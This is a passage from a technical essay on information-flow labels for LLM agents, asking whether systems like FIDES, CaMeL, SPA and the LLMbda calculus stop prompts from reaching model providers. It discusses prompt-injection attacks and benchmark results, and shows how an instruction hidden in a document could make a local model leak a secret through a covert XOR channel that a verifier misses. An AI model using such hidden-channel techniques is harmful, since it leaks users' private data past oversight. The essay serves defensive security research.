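| | C acts for P; label {Alice: Alice, P} | Every recipient listed; label {Alice: Alice, P, C} |
|---|---|---|
| What the system records about M | M acts for P | M is a recipient of prompts to P |
| Who may read the calendar afterwards | Alice, P, C and M | Alice, P and C |
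| The next prompt with the calendar | The scaffold sends it | The scaffold refuses |
| What Alice has to do | Nothing | Add M to the label, or use a service that avoids M |

The acts-for relation can add a new reader without Alice's decision. Myers and Liskov let anyone with q's authority declare that p acts for q. They don't require authority from p, since the declaration only gives p more power, or from the people whose data q may read. So P can admit M as a reader on its own authority. This resembles a general authorisation under Article 28, except that Alice's employer gets neither notice nor a chance to object.

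The acts-for relation is transitive, so if M hires a support firm N and declares that N acts for M, then N also acts for P and may read the calendar. Each company added to the chain can add another in the same way.

Acts-for may also grant much more than reading. A subprocessor that acts for P can declassify any data that P owns. If Alice had let P act for her, perhaps to manage her calendar, then C and M could act for her too. They could declassify her offer letter, although they only needed to run a model. Myers and Liskov recognise that acts-for transfers all powers or none, and suggest splitting it into narrower relations, such as reads-for and declassifies-for. A reads-for relation would stop M from declassifying anything, but P could still decide who reads the data.

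Alice also cannot exclude one subprocessor, C, while trusting the provider, P. If C acts for P, deleting C from her label {Alice: Alice, P, C} changes nothing, because C can still read whatever P may read. This is a problem for an employer that competes with C but is willing to let P see its documents. With plain lists and no acts-for relation, the label {Alice: Alice, P} does what the employer wants. The scaffold refuses any prompt that would go through C and allows one that P will process on its own machines.

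If labels list recipients, data must be relabeled before a new recipient can read it. Adding M to a label is a declassification, because it gives the data a new reader, so it needs the owner's authority. If Alice has 5,000 files labeled {Alice: Alice, P, C}, someone has to change all 5,000 labels or the assistant can no longer use those files. When a prompt mixes data from several owners, each owner has to add M. People asked to do this every few months may well approve each change without reading it.

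Alice could avoid this with a group of approved recipients, G, but only if membership lets P read her files without letting P pass that right on. Ordinary acts-for membership is too strong. Suppose Alice labels her files {Alice: Alice, G} and lets P and C act for G. When M comes along, she can add it to G once and leave the labels alone. But the acts-for relation is transitive, so if P declares that M acts for P, then M acts for G without Alice having added it.

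Another solution is to control who edits the acts-for relation. Myers and Liskov describe it as a database that needs access control because changes to it are so powerful. A company could keep this database on its own systems, refuse all entries from providers, and record that M acts for P only after its own review. That takes one entry instead of thousands of new labels, and whoever runs the database decides instead of P. However, Alice may not have a say, even over her own letter.

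Listing recipients also fails if nobody updates D. If D still lists only P and C, the scaffold compares {P, C} with {Alice, P, C}, approves the prompt, and sends the calendar to M. The strict label protects Alice only if someone reads the provider's notice and updates the list before M starts work. If Alice later removes M from her labels, the scaffold stops sending M new prompts, but M still has whatever it kept from the earlier ones.

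### Labels written as logic

Acts-for requires everyone to agree on a record of who acts for whom. In *Disjunction Category Labels*, Stefan, Russo and colleagues use no such central record. They write a label as a logical formula that joins the names of principals with "and" (∧) and "or" (∨).

A label of this type has one formula for confidentiality and another for integrity. According to the library documentation on Hackage, an archive of code for the programming language Haskell, each formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", and each clause is a list of principals joined by "or". For confidentiality, a clause restricts who may read, receive or pass on the data. The calendar and the letter get these formulas:

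- calendar: Alice ∨ P ∨ C
- offer letter: Alice ∨ Bob

Anyone reading data derived from both has to satisfy both clauses, so its formula is (Alice ∨ P ∨ C) ∧ (Alice ∨ Bob). Alice appears in both clauses, so she can read the result on her own. P satisfies only the first clause and Bob only the second. For individual readers, the formula gives the same answer as the intersection {Alice, P, C} ∩ {Alice, Bob} = {Alice}.

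To check whether data may go to a sink, the system tests whether the sink's formula logically implies the data's formula. The connection to the model is readable by P or by C, so its formula is P ∨ C. For the calendar, the test is whether

P ∨ C implies Alice ∨ P ∨ C.

The sink's formula, P ∨ C, implies the calendar's formula, so the scaffold may send the calendar. It doesn't imply the letter's formula, Alice ∨ Bob, so the scaffold may not send the letter. Once M joins, the sink's formula becomes P ∨ C ∨ M, which no longer implies the calendar's formula, and the scaffold refuses to send the calendar until someone adds M to its label. Listing recipients gives the same result.

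The sink's formula should be P ∨ C because each company can read the prompt without the other. P ∧ C would describe a sink where a reader needs the authority of both companies at once. Since P ∧ C implies Alice ∨ P, the system would approve a file that only Alice and P may read, and C would get a copy.

These labels are simpler than Myers and Liskov's, but they don't distinguish owners from readers. Every principal in a clause owns it, so code that runs with P's privileges can declassify data labeled Alice ∨ P ∨ C, even if Alice wanted P only to read it. This hardly matters on P's servers, because Alice's labels don't apply there. But if P also wrote the scaffold on Alice's computer, as OpenAI did with Codex, that scaffold should run without P's privileges.

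A principal in this library is a string that the programmer chooses, such as a user name or a web address. The address of P's service would be a convenient name for P, but it doesn't identify the companies behind the service, so the programmer still has to find out their names and write them into the formula.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, an agent system that uses disjunction category labels. The model writes small Haskell programs, and ELBA runs only those that pass Haskell's type checker. A library called LIO keeps a "current label" for each computation, which rises as the computation reads labeled data. Before the computation writes to a sink, LIO compares the current label with the sink's. The current label has the same role as the label on the conversation history and causes the same problem, because one restricted input limits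 everything afterwards.

LIO can partly avoid this problem with a function called toLabeled, which runs part of a program separately. ELBA can use it to start a second agent, let that agent read restricted data, and get back a sealed result with its own label. The first agent can pass the sealed result to a tool without opening it, so the first agent's current label doesn't rise. If only the second agent read Alice's letter, she could go on to ask the first for her soup recipe. But the second agent also needs a model, and if it uses P's, its prompt contains the letter, and a check on that prompt would refuse it for the same reason as before.

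Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system enforces also holds for programs that contain agents. They define these properties over tool calls with observable effects. A query to the model isn't one of these calls, so the proof doesn't establish that P may read the prompt. ELBA could check this by comparing the current label with P ∨ C each time a program calls an agent, before the model is contacted.

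That check would be added to a system whose label policies already make it considerably less useful. Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA on 21 workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack. With no attacks, ELBA completed 14 to 18 of the tasks without label policies, depending on the model, and 8 to 10 with them. With the policies on, it resisted all 735 simulated attacks for each of the four models, even when Zhou and colleagues forced the agents that had read malicious text to obey it. Without the policies, it resisted only 425 for one of the models.

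### Giving each machine a limit

All of these checks happen when a program is about to send something. In the early 2000s, Zdancewic and colleagues instead checked programs at compile time, in their work on secure program partitioning. They wanted to run one program across several computers, or hosts, that its users trusted to different degrees. Each host had a label that limited how confidential the data it received could be. The compiler divided the program so that no host received data above its limit, and rejected the program if no such division existed.

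A host's label is the set of everyone who can read data on that host. Alice's laptop might have the label {Alice} and P's service the label {P, C}. Her offer letter, labeled {Alice, Bob}, may be on the laptop, because {Alice} ⊆ {Alice, Bob}, but it may not go to P. If the laptop has a small model, the system can summarise the letter there and send P only the parts of the job that don't involve the letter. If the laptop has no model, the system can reject the task before it starts.

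This rule makes the same comparison as the rule for prompts, but the limit is attached to the machine. The author of a new agent doesn't have to add a check, because the label on P's service covers every agent that uses it. When P adds M, somebody changes that label to {P, C, M}, and all the company's agents stop sending P data that M may not read.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, present a modern agent with similar limits on its tools. SPA queries one model, the planner, to write a complete plan before any tool runs. It then works out the label of every value in the plan and checks each step. For each tool f, the company that deploys the agent sets C_in(f), the highest confidentiality level that f may receive. A value with confidentiality label C(v) may go to f only if

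C(v) ⊑ C_in(f).

SPA also catches implicit flows, such as an email greeting that Carol gets only if a salary is high enough. The email gets the salary's restrictions, so SPA rejects the plan unless the email tool is allowed to receive data that is as confidential as the salary.

But SPA sets no such limit for its quarantined model, which reads emails and documents. Girrens and Wang argue that this model needs no limit because it has no external side effects and can't call tools. Its answers inherit the restrictions of everything in its prompt, so a summary of a secret file stays secret. That reasoning is sound if the model runs on a machine that Alice controls. If P runs it, each query sends the file to P and C, which is an external effect even if the model only writes a summary.

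A small change would fix this. SPA's lattice of confidentiality levels doesn't have to be a single ranking from public to secret, so a company could use reader sets as the levels and set C_in = {P, C} for the quarantined model. Suppose a plan reads the letter in offer.txt, has the model summarise it, and emails the summary to Bob. The letter is labelled {Alice, Bob}, and {Alice, Bob} ⊑ {P, C} is false because the letter's reader set doesn't include both companies. If the file tool's policy gives that label in advance, SPA can reject the plan before the tool opens the file.

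It is hard to estimate from the results so far how many useful tasks such a limit on the model's readers would block. Turning on SPA's label checks cut its success rate on AgentDojo tasks without attacks from 53% to 29%, but Girrens and Wang attribute most of that drop to integrity checks, which stop untrusted data from driving important actions rather than limit who can read data.

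## Why does treating the model's answer as arbitrary miss the disclosure?

Girrens and Wang set no limit on SPA's quarantined model because they consider it to have no external side effects. A proof about an agent can rest on the same mistaken assumption without stating it, depending on how the proof represents the call to the model.

A program verifier is a tool that proves facts about every possible run of a program. It can follow the scaffold's code line by line, but it can't do that for a language model with billions of parameters. The easy solution is to replace the call

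r := model(p)

with

r := any value,

where p is the prompt and r is the answer. This is the arbitrary-output abstraction. It suits some safety questions very well, but it can hide the fact that P received the prompt.

### What arbitrary answers can prove

Suppose Alice wants to be sure that her assistant never deletes a file. Its scaffold repeats these steps:

1. p := the conversation history
2. r := model(p)
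3. If r requests the file-reading tool or the email tool, run that tool. Otherwise, show r to Alice.

The verifier lets r be anything, including a request to delete offer.txt. Step 3 would only show Alice that request as text. No possible answer leads to a deletion, so no answer from the real model does. The proof still holds if P replaces the model or an attacker's text takes control of the model.

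Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the definitions behind this argument. A trace is the sequence of states that a system goes through in one run. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. "No file is deleted" is a trace property because anyone can check it by looking at one run at a time. If every real run is also a run of the simplified program, and every run of the simplified program is safe, then every real run is safe:

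real runs ⊆ simplified runs ⊆ safe runs.

The drawback is false alarms. If step 3 also allowed a deletion tool, the verifier would reject the scaffold even if the real model never used that tool.

The argument also requires the simplified program to keep every event that the property refers to. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples of a trace property is a ban on writing to the network after reading a file. If the real assistant has no email tool and reads offer.txt, its next query breaks the ban by sending the letter over the network to P. The simplified assistant never writes to the network, because the replacement removed the only step that did. The verifier would therefore certify that the assistant obeys the ban, even though the real assistant violates it every time it reads a file.

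### The prompt has no recipient

After the replacement, nothing uses p, so a compiler could delete step 1 as dead code. The rule for prompts compares the prompt's reader set with its recipients when the prompt is sent. The simplified program never sends the prompt, so the rule never applies.

Suppose two versions of the assistant differ only in whether they put the offer letter into the prompt. Once the verifier replaces the model call with an arbitrary answer, the prompt is no longer used, so both versions have the same possible effects. A verifier that examines only those effects has to accept both or reject both, even though only one of them gives P the letter.

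### The answer loses its label

Under the cautious labeling rule, an answer carries the join of the labels in its prompt. An arbitrary value that replaces the answer has no inputs, so its label is the join of no labels, which is the lowest label, public. Suppose the model summarises the offer letter, including Alice's salary, and the scaffold emails the summary to Carol, who isn't allowed to read the letter. A verifier that works out labels from the simplified program would label the summary public and approve the email.

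Keeping the prompt's label on the answer solves this, even if the text can still be anything. The summary is then labeled {Alice, Bob}, and the verifier rejects the email to Carol. However, labeling the answer doesn't protect the prompt. Checking the prompt also doesn't stop the email to Carol if the answer comes back labeled public, because P may be allowed to read a file that Carol isn't.

### A secure description of an insecure program

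The verifier could test noninterference directly instead of using labels. Suppose a small model on Alice's laptop reads the offer letter and writes a question, which the scaffold sends to P. This time the verifier records what P receives, but it treats the local model's answer as arbitrary.

Noninterference requires that changing the salary in the letter change nothing that P sees. But when a program makes arbitrary choices, P may see different questions in two runs even if the salary is the same. Definitions for such programs therefore compare what P could see. Clarkson and Schneider's version of one such definition, generalized noninterference, requires that for any two runs t₁ and t₂ of a system, there is a third run t₃ with the secret inputs of t₁ and the observable events of t₂. Roughly, this means that whatever P sees, the letter could have contained any salary.

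| Run | Salary in the letter | Question P receives |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 50,000 | Is 50,000 a fair starting salary? |
| t₂ | 90,000 | Is 90,000 a fair starting salary? |
| t₃, which must also be possible | 50,000 | Is 90,000 a fair starting salary? |

In the simplified program, the model may return any string, so t₃ is possible. The same is true for every other pair of runs, so the program satisfies the definition. But the real local model copies the salary from the letter, so it never produces a question about 90,000 when the letter contains 50,000. This means t₃ doesn't exist, and P can read Alice's salary from the question.

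Replacing "any value" with a real model is a refinement. One system refines another if it has only some of the other's behaviours. Programmers rely on refinement to prove something about a simple description and fill in the details later, but a refinement can reveal secrets that the original system does not. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. A system that always outputs the secret bit is a refinement of this one, yet it reveals the secret every time.

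This is known as the refinement paradox. *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2013) cites work on it from 1988 and 1994. Clarkson and Schneider explain it by distinguishing trace properties from hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of systems, each of which is a set of runs, so it can express requirements about how runs relate to one another. An example is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. If a system has two equally weighted runs, with response times of 0.5 and 1.3 seconds, the mean is 0.9 seconds and the system complies. Removing the faster run raises the mean to 1.3 seconds, so the system no longer complies.

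Removing runs can't break a trace property, because every remaining run was already acceptable. It can break generalized noninterference by removing t₃, a run that the policy requires to exist. All the information-flow policies that Clarkson and Schneider examined were hyperproperties, not trace properties.

Some hyperproperties do survive refinement. Observational determinism requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to an observer continue to look the same, and removing runs can't create a new pair that breaks this rule. But a verifier that used this definition would reject almost every agent. Suppose the local model suggests a soup recipe without having read any secret, and the scaffold sends the recipe to P. If the recipe may be any text, two runs can send P different recipes, and the verifier reports a violation even though no secret leaked. Under the same assumption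 of arbitrary answers, generalized noninterference accepts an agent that does leak.

Van der Meyden and Zhang study a similar problem with schedulers, which decide which part of a system acts next. They mostly assume that the scheduler's decisions don't depend on what the secret user does. Some of the security definitions they compare concern what an observer can deduce. Even under that assumption, refinement preserves only those of them that require the system to stay secure if the observer learns the schedule. The assumption is reasonable for a scheduler but not for a model summarising a letter, because the summary has to depend on the letter.

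### The LLMbda calculus

A better approach is to represent the model as something that answers from its prompt. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, do this in their LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language based on functions. A running program has a conversation, which is a list of messages with one label for the whole list. Programs can use these operations on it:

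- `send` adds a message to the conversation and raises the conversation's label to cover it.
- `recv` gets an answer from the model, adds it to the conversation, and parses and runs it as code.
- `fork` runs part of a program on a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

Garby and colleagues treat the model as a probability distribution over answers that depends on the conversation. Anything the program computes by running an answer gets at least the conversation's label, so a summary of a secret letter can't be labeled public. Their theorems make no assumption about how the program parses the answer, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the answer's text.

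Garby and colleagues also avoid the refinement paradox. A proof that treats the model's output as arbitrary covers a program with a choice left open, and using a real model then fixes that choice, possibly in a way that depends on the secret. Garby and colleagues instead prove that for every model M, the program that uses M satisfies their security property. They compare two runs with the same M, so no such choice remains open.

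Their main theorem is a form of noninterference that allows for chance and for programs that never finish. It compares two starting points that look the same to an observer at some label m. Each starting point gives a probability for every result the observer might see. The two sets of probabilities must be compatible, meaning that a single distribution, with a total of at most 1, gives every result a probability at least as high as it has in either set.

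For example, suppose that with one salary the program outputs "yes" with probability 0.6 and otherwise never finishes. With another salary it outputs "yes" with probability 0.5, "no" with probability 0.3, and otherwise never finishes. These two behaviors are compatible because a distribution with 0.6 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no" covers both and adds up to 0.9. But suppose the program always finishes, and outputs "yes" 90% of the time for one salary and 10% of the time for the other. A distribution that covers both would need 0.9 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", which adds up to more than 1, so the theorem rules out this program.

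This last leak shows only in the probabilities of the answers. Both answers are possible with either salary, so comparing sets of possible answers would miss it. For programs that always finish, the theorem requires the observer's two distributions to be identical. If the model is deterministic, the theorem reduces to the ordinary version, in which two runs that both finish must look the same to the observer.

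### What the observer in the theorem sees

Adding probabilities doesn't change who observes the program or when. The observer sees the final state, which consists of the conversation and the program's value at the end. The theorem therefore includes the conversation, but this doesn't make the observer equivalent to P.

The definition lets the observer see a conversation only if the conversation's label allows it, so two conversations that the observer may not read count as indistinguishable, whatever they contain. Suppose the observer's label is {P, C} and the program puts Alice's offer letter into the conversation. The conversation's label becomes {Alice, Bob}, so under the definition the observer sees none of its text. But P receives all of it at the next call to the model.

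The observer also misses messages that are gone by the end. Consider this program, in which `@` combines `send` and `recv`:

`let _ = fork @(letter) in "done"`

The program sends the letter to the model in a temporary copy of the conversation, discards the answer and returns the word "done". If it finishes, the final conversation is the original one and the final value is a public "done", whatever the letter contains. The program therefore satisfies the theorem, even though P has received the letter.

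Programs in the calculus use `fork` and `clear` to isolate untrusted text. For example, Garby and colleagues define a function called `quarantine` that asks the model about untrusted text in a forked and cleared conversation, so the text can't influence what the agent does later. However, the provider still receives the text.

The calculus comes with an interpreter that queries real models. Each time a program calls `recv`, the interpreter turns the conversation into a web request, sends it to the provider and returns the reply. The proofs treat this code as a fixed but unspecified function, and evaluating a mathematical function discloses nothing to anyone. Garby and colleagues prove that the interpreter returns what the calculus predicts, using the Lean proof assistant to check every step, but their proof doesn't cover who reads the request.

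Tests wouldn't reveal the omission either. Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in the calculus and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. These tests measure whether an attacker's instructions succeed, so an agent can pass them while sending account data to its model provider.

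The calculus already has most of what a check on P would need. Despite its name, `send` only adds text to a list that the interpreter holds. The text leaves when the program calls `recv`, so that is where the check belongs. With ℓ_c for the conversation's label, `recv` should go ahead only if

ℓ_c ⊑ {P, C}.

Making this check part of the rule for `recv` applies it to both the scaffold's code and the model's code. A program could instead perform the check itself before each call, using the calculus's `assert` operation, which stops the program when a value's label is too high. But the model can write code that calls `recv` directly, and that code might skip the check.

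### Providers that react to what they receive

A provider also reacts to what the agent sends it. We can represent this simply as a strategy, a rule that determines each answer from everything the provider has received so far. Van der Meyden and Zhang credit Wittbold and Johnson (1990) with a definition of security based on strategies. It requires that no secret reach the observer even if the observer has planted a Trojan horse on the secret side. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* describes such an accomplice as a "mole" that leaks information through an agreed code.

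Here is how a mole could use Alice's local model. The scaffold picks a random bit x and gives it to the local model along with the offer letter. The model returns a bit y, and the scaffold sends P the combination x ⊕ y, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If the model had to choose y without seeing x, P would receive the equivalent of a coin flip. But the model does see x. An attacker who can hide an instruction in the letter could tell it to return y = x ⊕ s, where s is 1 if the salary is above 60,000 and 0 otherwise. P then receives

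x ⊕ (x ⊕ s) = s.

A verifier that lets y be either bit finds that P can receive 0 or 1 whatever the salary is, so it classifies the message as harmless. To detect the leak, it must consider a local model that computes y from x and the letter.

P needs a strategy too, because it observes the agent and writes the answers that steer it. If P's model sees a file called offer.txt in a directory listing, it can request that file in its next answer. A proof about P should therefore hold for every strategy P might use.

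Garby and colleagues' interpreter comes close to this. In their proofs, a function chosen in advance computes each answer from the call number and the current conversation. A real provider may have kept prompts that the program has since cleared or left behind in a fork, and it can use those too. To cover this case, each answer has to depend on every prompt P has received, including those no longer in the conversation.

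### A model call that P can observe

A verifier can still use arbitrary answers if it represents the call to the model differently. Write R(p) for the prompt's reader set and, as before, D for its recipients. Instead of `r := any value`, the call becomes:

1. Stop unless D ⊆ R(p).
2. Record the event "P receives p".
3. Let r be any value, with a label such that R(r) ⊆ R(p).

The second step gives the prompt a recipient again, so the verifier would now detect that Alice's assistant breaks the ban on network writes. The third step limits the answer's readers to those of the prompt, which prevents the summary from going to Carol. For example, if the prompt contains the calendar labeled {Alice, P, C}, the answer's readers can be at most Alice, P and C.

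The label check is a property of single runs. A run is acceptable if everything P receives has a label that allows every member of D to read it. Clarkson and Schneider similarly classify access control as a trace property, because each operation in a run must be within the requester's rights. If the check holds for every possible answer, it also holds for the answers the real model gives, so the refinement paradox doesn't arise. A verifier can therefore use arbitrary answers to confirm that no path through the scaffold avoids the check.

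This proves something about labels, but Alice cares about her salary. If a tool reads the offer letter and labels it public by mistake, the scaffold will send the letter to P without violating the property. To connect the labels to the secret, someone has to compare two runs, and this requires a few assumptions:

- P answers according to a strategy, so it gives the same answers if it has received the same prompts.
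- The labels are right. Data that P may read was computed only from other data that P may read.
- The scaffold decides whether and when to query P using only data that P may read.

Two runs start with the same data wherever P may read it, but may differ in everything else. For example, the salary in Alice's letter may be 50,000 in one run and 90,000 in the other. The claim is that P receives the same prompts in both runs, and the proof is by induction on the number of prompts.

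Before the first query, P has received nothing, so there is nothing to compare. Suppose the first n prompts were the same in both runs. P's strategy then gives the same n answers. The scaffold data that P may read comes from the same starting data and the same answers, so it is also the same in both runs. The decision to make the next query depends only on that data, so both runs make the query or neither does. If they do, the label check guarantees that P may read everything in prompt n + 1, so by the second assumption that prompt is the same in both runs.

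The same argument applies to C and anyone else in D. If Alice later adds P to the letter's label, P is allowed to read the letter, and the claim no longer covers it.

Real models choose their answers partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The proof can handle this by fixing the random choices in advance and using the same ones in both runs. Garby and colleagues justify a similar step in their calculus. They prove that drawing all the model's possible answers at random first, then running the program with no further randomness, gives each outcome the same probability as sampling answers during the run. If P receives the same prompts in both runs however the random choices turn out, then the probabilities of what it receives are also the same in both.

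One run might also crash or get stuck on something that depends on the salary. P would then receive fewer prompts in that run, though those it received would match the other run's. Garby and colleagues' theorem ignores whether programs finish, so it would allow this difference.

The assumption about the scaffold's decisions is the hardest to satisfy, because any implicit flow to P violates it. If a local model reads the offer letter and has the scaffold ask P for a soup recipe only when the salary is above 60,000, the question is public and passes the label check, but whether P receives it depends on the salary. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks when they settle for explicit secrecy.

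The LLMbda calculus is stricter here. It tracks the labels of the data that led the program to its current line, and `recv` runs only if those labels may flow to the conversation's label. If `recv` also required the conversation's label to flow to {P, C}, the decision to query P could depend only on data that P and C may read. A program that used the letter to decide whether to ask for the recipe would stop before asking. This would satisfy the assumption about the scaffold's decisions, but the theorem would still need a proof for an observer who sees each prompt as it arrives.

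## How do FIDES, CaMeL and similar systems treat the model call?

FIDES and CaMeL, two prominent designs that apply information-flow control to agents, do not compare a prompt's label with its recipients when they call a model, although this check would add one line to a formal description of the call. Both were designed mainly to stop prompt injection, and for that purpose they can keep data away from the planning model, which chooses the agent's actions. This may also keep the data from the provider, unless the provider receives it through another model.

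### FIDES checks tool calls but not queries

Costa and colleagues base the design of FIDES on a threat model, which is a list of what an attacker can see and do. Their attacker can plant text in web pages, emails and other sources that tools read, and can observe the effects of some tool calls. For instance, a search of the public web may show up in a website's visitor statistics. But the attacker doesn't directly observe the queries to the model or its answers. Costa and colleagues treat the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted.

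Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, attribute the same assumption to FIDES, CaMeL and a third system, RTBAS. In all three, the user, the planning model and the tools are trusted, while the data that the tools fetch may contain an attack.

A model can be trusted in the sense that no attacker has tampered with it, and a company can be trusted to read a document. Alice can believe that no attacker has tampered with P's model and still not want P to have her offer letter. The threat model covers the first kind of trust and assumes the second.

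FIDES has a planner, which is the code that picks the next action, and a loop that carries the action out. The loop handles the agent's three possible actions as follows:

- **Query.** The loop sends the prompt to the model without checking a policy.
- **MakeCall.** The loop compares the labels on the tool call with the tool's policy. If the call passes, the loop runs the tool and labels the result. Otherwise it refuses.
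- **Finish.** The loop returns the final answer to the user without a check.

The loop already has the history's label when it sends the prompt. It uses this label for the answer but never compares it with the prompt's recipients.

Costa and colleagues deliberately check policies only just before tool calls, because they "consider LLM queries and responses to the user as inconsequential". Where that isn't appropriate, they add, the loop can check the policy as soon as it receives an action from the planner. The check would then cover model queries, tool calls and responses to the user. For a query whose history has the reader set R, the policy could be the rule for prompts, D ⊆ R, with D = {P, C} in Alice's case.

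Moving the check is easy, but recovering from a refusal is harder. When a policy blocks a tool call in Costa and colleagues' experiments, the scaffold reports this to the model, which can try something else. If a policy blocked the query to the model itself, the scaffold couldn't rely on that model to find an alternative. It would have to remove the offending message, switch to a model that is allowed to read it, or ask Alice what to do.

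### The offer letter as a variable

FIDES can often avoid this problem by keeping the letter out of the history. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the history's, the scaffold stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If only one field of a structured result has a stricter label, the scaffold hides only that field. The model can use the name in a later tool call, and the scaffold substitutes the stored data before running the tool.

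Suppose Alice asks her assistant to send Bob the whole letter. It would work like this:

1. The scaffold queries P's model with Alice's request, and the model asks for offer.txt.
2. The scaffold reads the file. The history is public and the letter's label is {Alice, Bob}, so the scaffold stores the letter as `#read_file_0`.
3. The scaffold queries the model again, with only the variable name in the history. The model requests an email to Bob with `#read_file_0` as the body.
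4. The scaffold puts the letter into the email, checks that Bob may read it, and sends it.

P never receives the letter. Costa and colleagues place 26 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in this category, where the agent can finish without any model reading the untrusted data that the tools return.

But Alice wanted a summary, and some model has to read the letter to write one. FIDES offers two tools for this. The first, `inspect`, copies a variable's contents into the history. The next query sends the letter to P and C, and the history's reader set shrinks to {Alice, Bob}. The second, `query_llm`, sends a question and the variable's contents to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and puts the summary in a new variable. The planning model can have the summary emailed to Bob without seeing it.

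Someone also has to run the quarantined model, which the agent calls through `query_llm`. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o by default for both this model and the planning model. If P runs both models for Alice, P receives the letter as soon as the agent uses `query_llm`. P may receive the letter several times, because the planning model is instructed to ask for one piece of information per query. In an example from those instructions, the agent makes two separate queries to get a title and a date from the same variable.

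Since `query_llm` is a tool, the loop checks calls to it against policies. A company could give it the confidentiality policy that FIDES uses for email, treating the quarantined model's provider and cloud host as the recipients. The loop would then refuse to send the letter to P's model. Costa and colleagues list the policies they used for 27 tools, which do not include `query_llm`.

A company could also attach the policy to `inspect`. The variable and the history are both on Alice's computer, so this tool discloses nothing until the next query. But if the scaffold checks the policy only then, the letter is already in the history, and the scaffold has to block the whole conversation. Refusing `inspect` keeps the history usable, and the model can read the refusal and look for another way to do the task.

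The implemented versions of FIDES hide less than the design allows. Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data in their evaluation, and relied on the tool policies to protect confidential data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version for the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, which also puts untrusted content into variables. If Alice's letter is labelled "trusted", such an agent adds it to the history and sends it to P in full, but it hides a public web page that P could read anyway. Hiding untrusted content makes sense as a defence against prompt injection, but keeping secrets from the provider requires hiding confidential content. Microsoft mentions hiding confidential data in variables as future work.

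Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES and changed how variables are revealed. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a variable, which means confirming that its contents are trustworthy. If the agent opens a variable without endorsement, the scaffold reveals all the others too, because the history is already untrusted and hiding the rest no longer helps the agent act on its own. This reasoning holds for integrity but not for confidentiality. If one variable holds a web page and another holds a private email from a stranger, opening the web page would also send the email to the inference provider, P.

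Kolluri and colleagues also considered letting the user declassify data but decided against it. They think the right decision depends heavily on the situation, so it is better to ask the user to approve individual tool calls. This is a good argument for emails, but it doesn't help with the provider, because an ordinary query isn't a tool call and Alice would never be asked.

### What the secrecy proof can register

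Costa and colleagues argue that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy, which forbids copying secrets directly to an observer. Their formal version uses a datastore d that holds everything the tools read and write. Some of its variables are public, and the observer sees every change to them.

Each step of the loop has a function g that describes what the step does to the datastore. For a tool call, g(d) is the datastore after the tool has run. For a query, nothing in the datastore changes, so

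g(d) = d.

Write d₁ =_L d₂ when two datastores have the same public variables, whatever secrets they contain. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

A query always meets this requirement, whatever the prompt contains, because it leaves d₁ and d₂ unchanged and their public variables were already the same. Repeated queries also leave the datastore unchanged, so under this definition an agent that reads Alice's letter, sends it to P fifty times and stops is no different from one that does nothing.

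Costa and colleagues represent the model as a function of its prompt, and the answer keeps the prompt's label. They miss the disclosure of the prompt to the inference provider because their observer sees only the datastore, where the prompt never appears. This problem is separate from the abstraction that treats the model's output as arbitrary.

Two changes to the definition would fix this. It would need a variable called `inbox` that P can read and to which each query writes its prompt, and it would have to treat the conversation history as part of the state. The definition currently divides the agent into a command, which includes the history, and a state, which is the datastore, and compares what the same command does to two different datastores. Once the letter is in the history, it belongs to the command, so the query would write the same text to `inbox` in both cases, even if the salary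 in the file differs. If the history were part of the state, a different salary in the file would lead to a different prompt in `inbox`, and the query would count as a leak.

### What reaches CaMeL's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the idea of hiding data in variables. Willison proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them.

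If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. It sends the text to the quarantined model, stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`, and shows the summary to the user. The privileged model, which controls the tools, receives only the two variable names. An attacker's instructions in the email can therefore corrupt the summary but can't reach the privileged model.

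Willison also had a rule that assistants that mix private data with untrusted text should call only web interfaces they can trust not to leak the data. He was thinking of tools, but an agent usually reaches a hosted model through a web interface too, so the rule would also make sense for the quarantined model's provider.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, extends this pattern. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, quoting DeepMind's paper at length. The paper describes a weakness in the original pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes may get it to return a different address, so that the document goes to the attacker even though the privileged model planned the right steps.

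In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter records which values came from which others. It also attaches tags called capabilities to values, which can record where a value came from and who may read it. Before a tool runs, the tool's policy checks these tags. For example, an address that the quarantined model extracted from an email is not trusted, so the interpreter may ask the user before sending anything to it.

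For Alice's summary, the planning model might write:

```
letter = read_file("offer.txt")
summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise [letter]", output_schema=str)
send_email(recipient="bob@example.com", body=summary)
```

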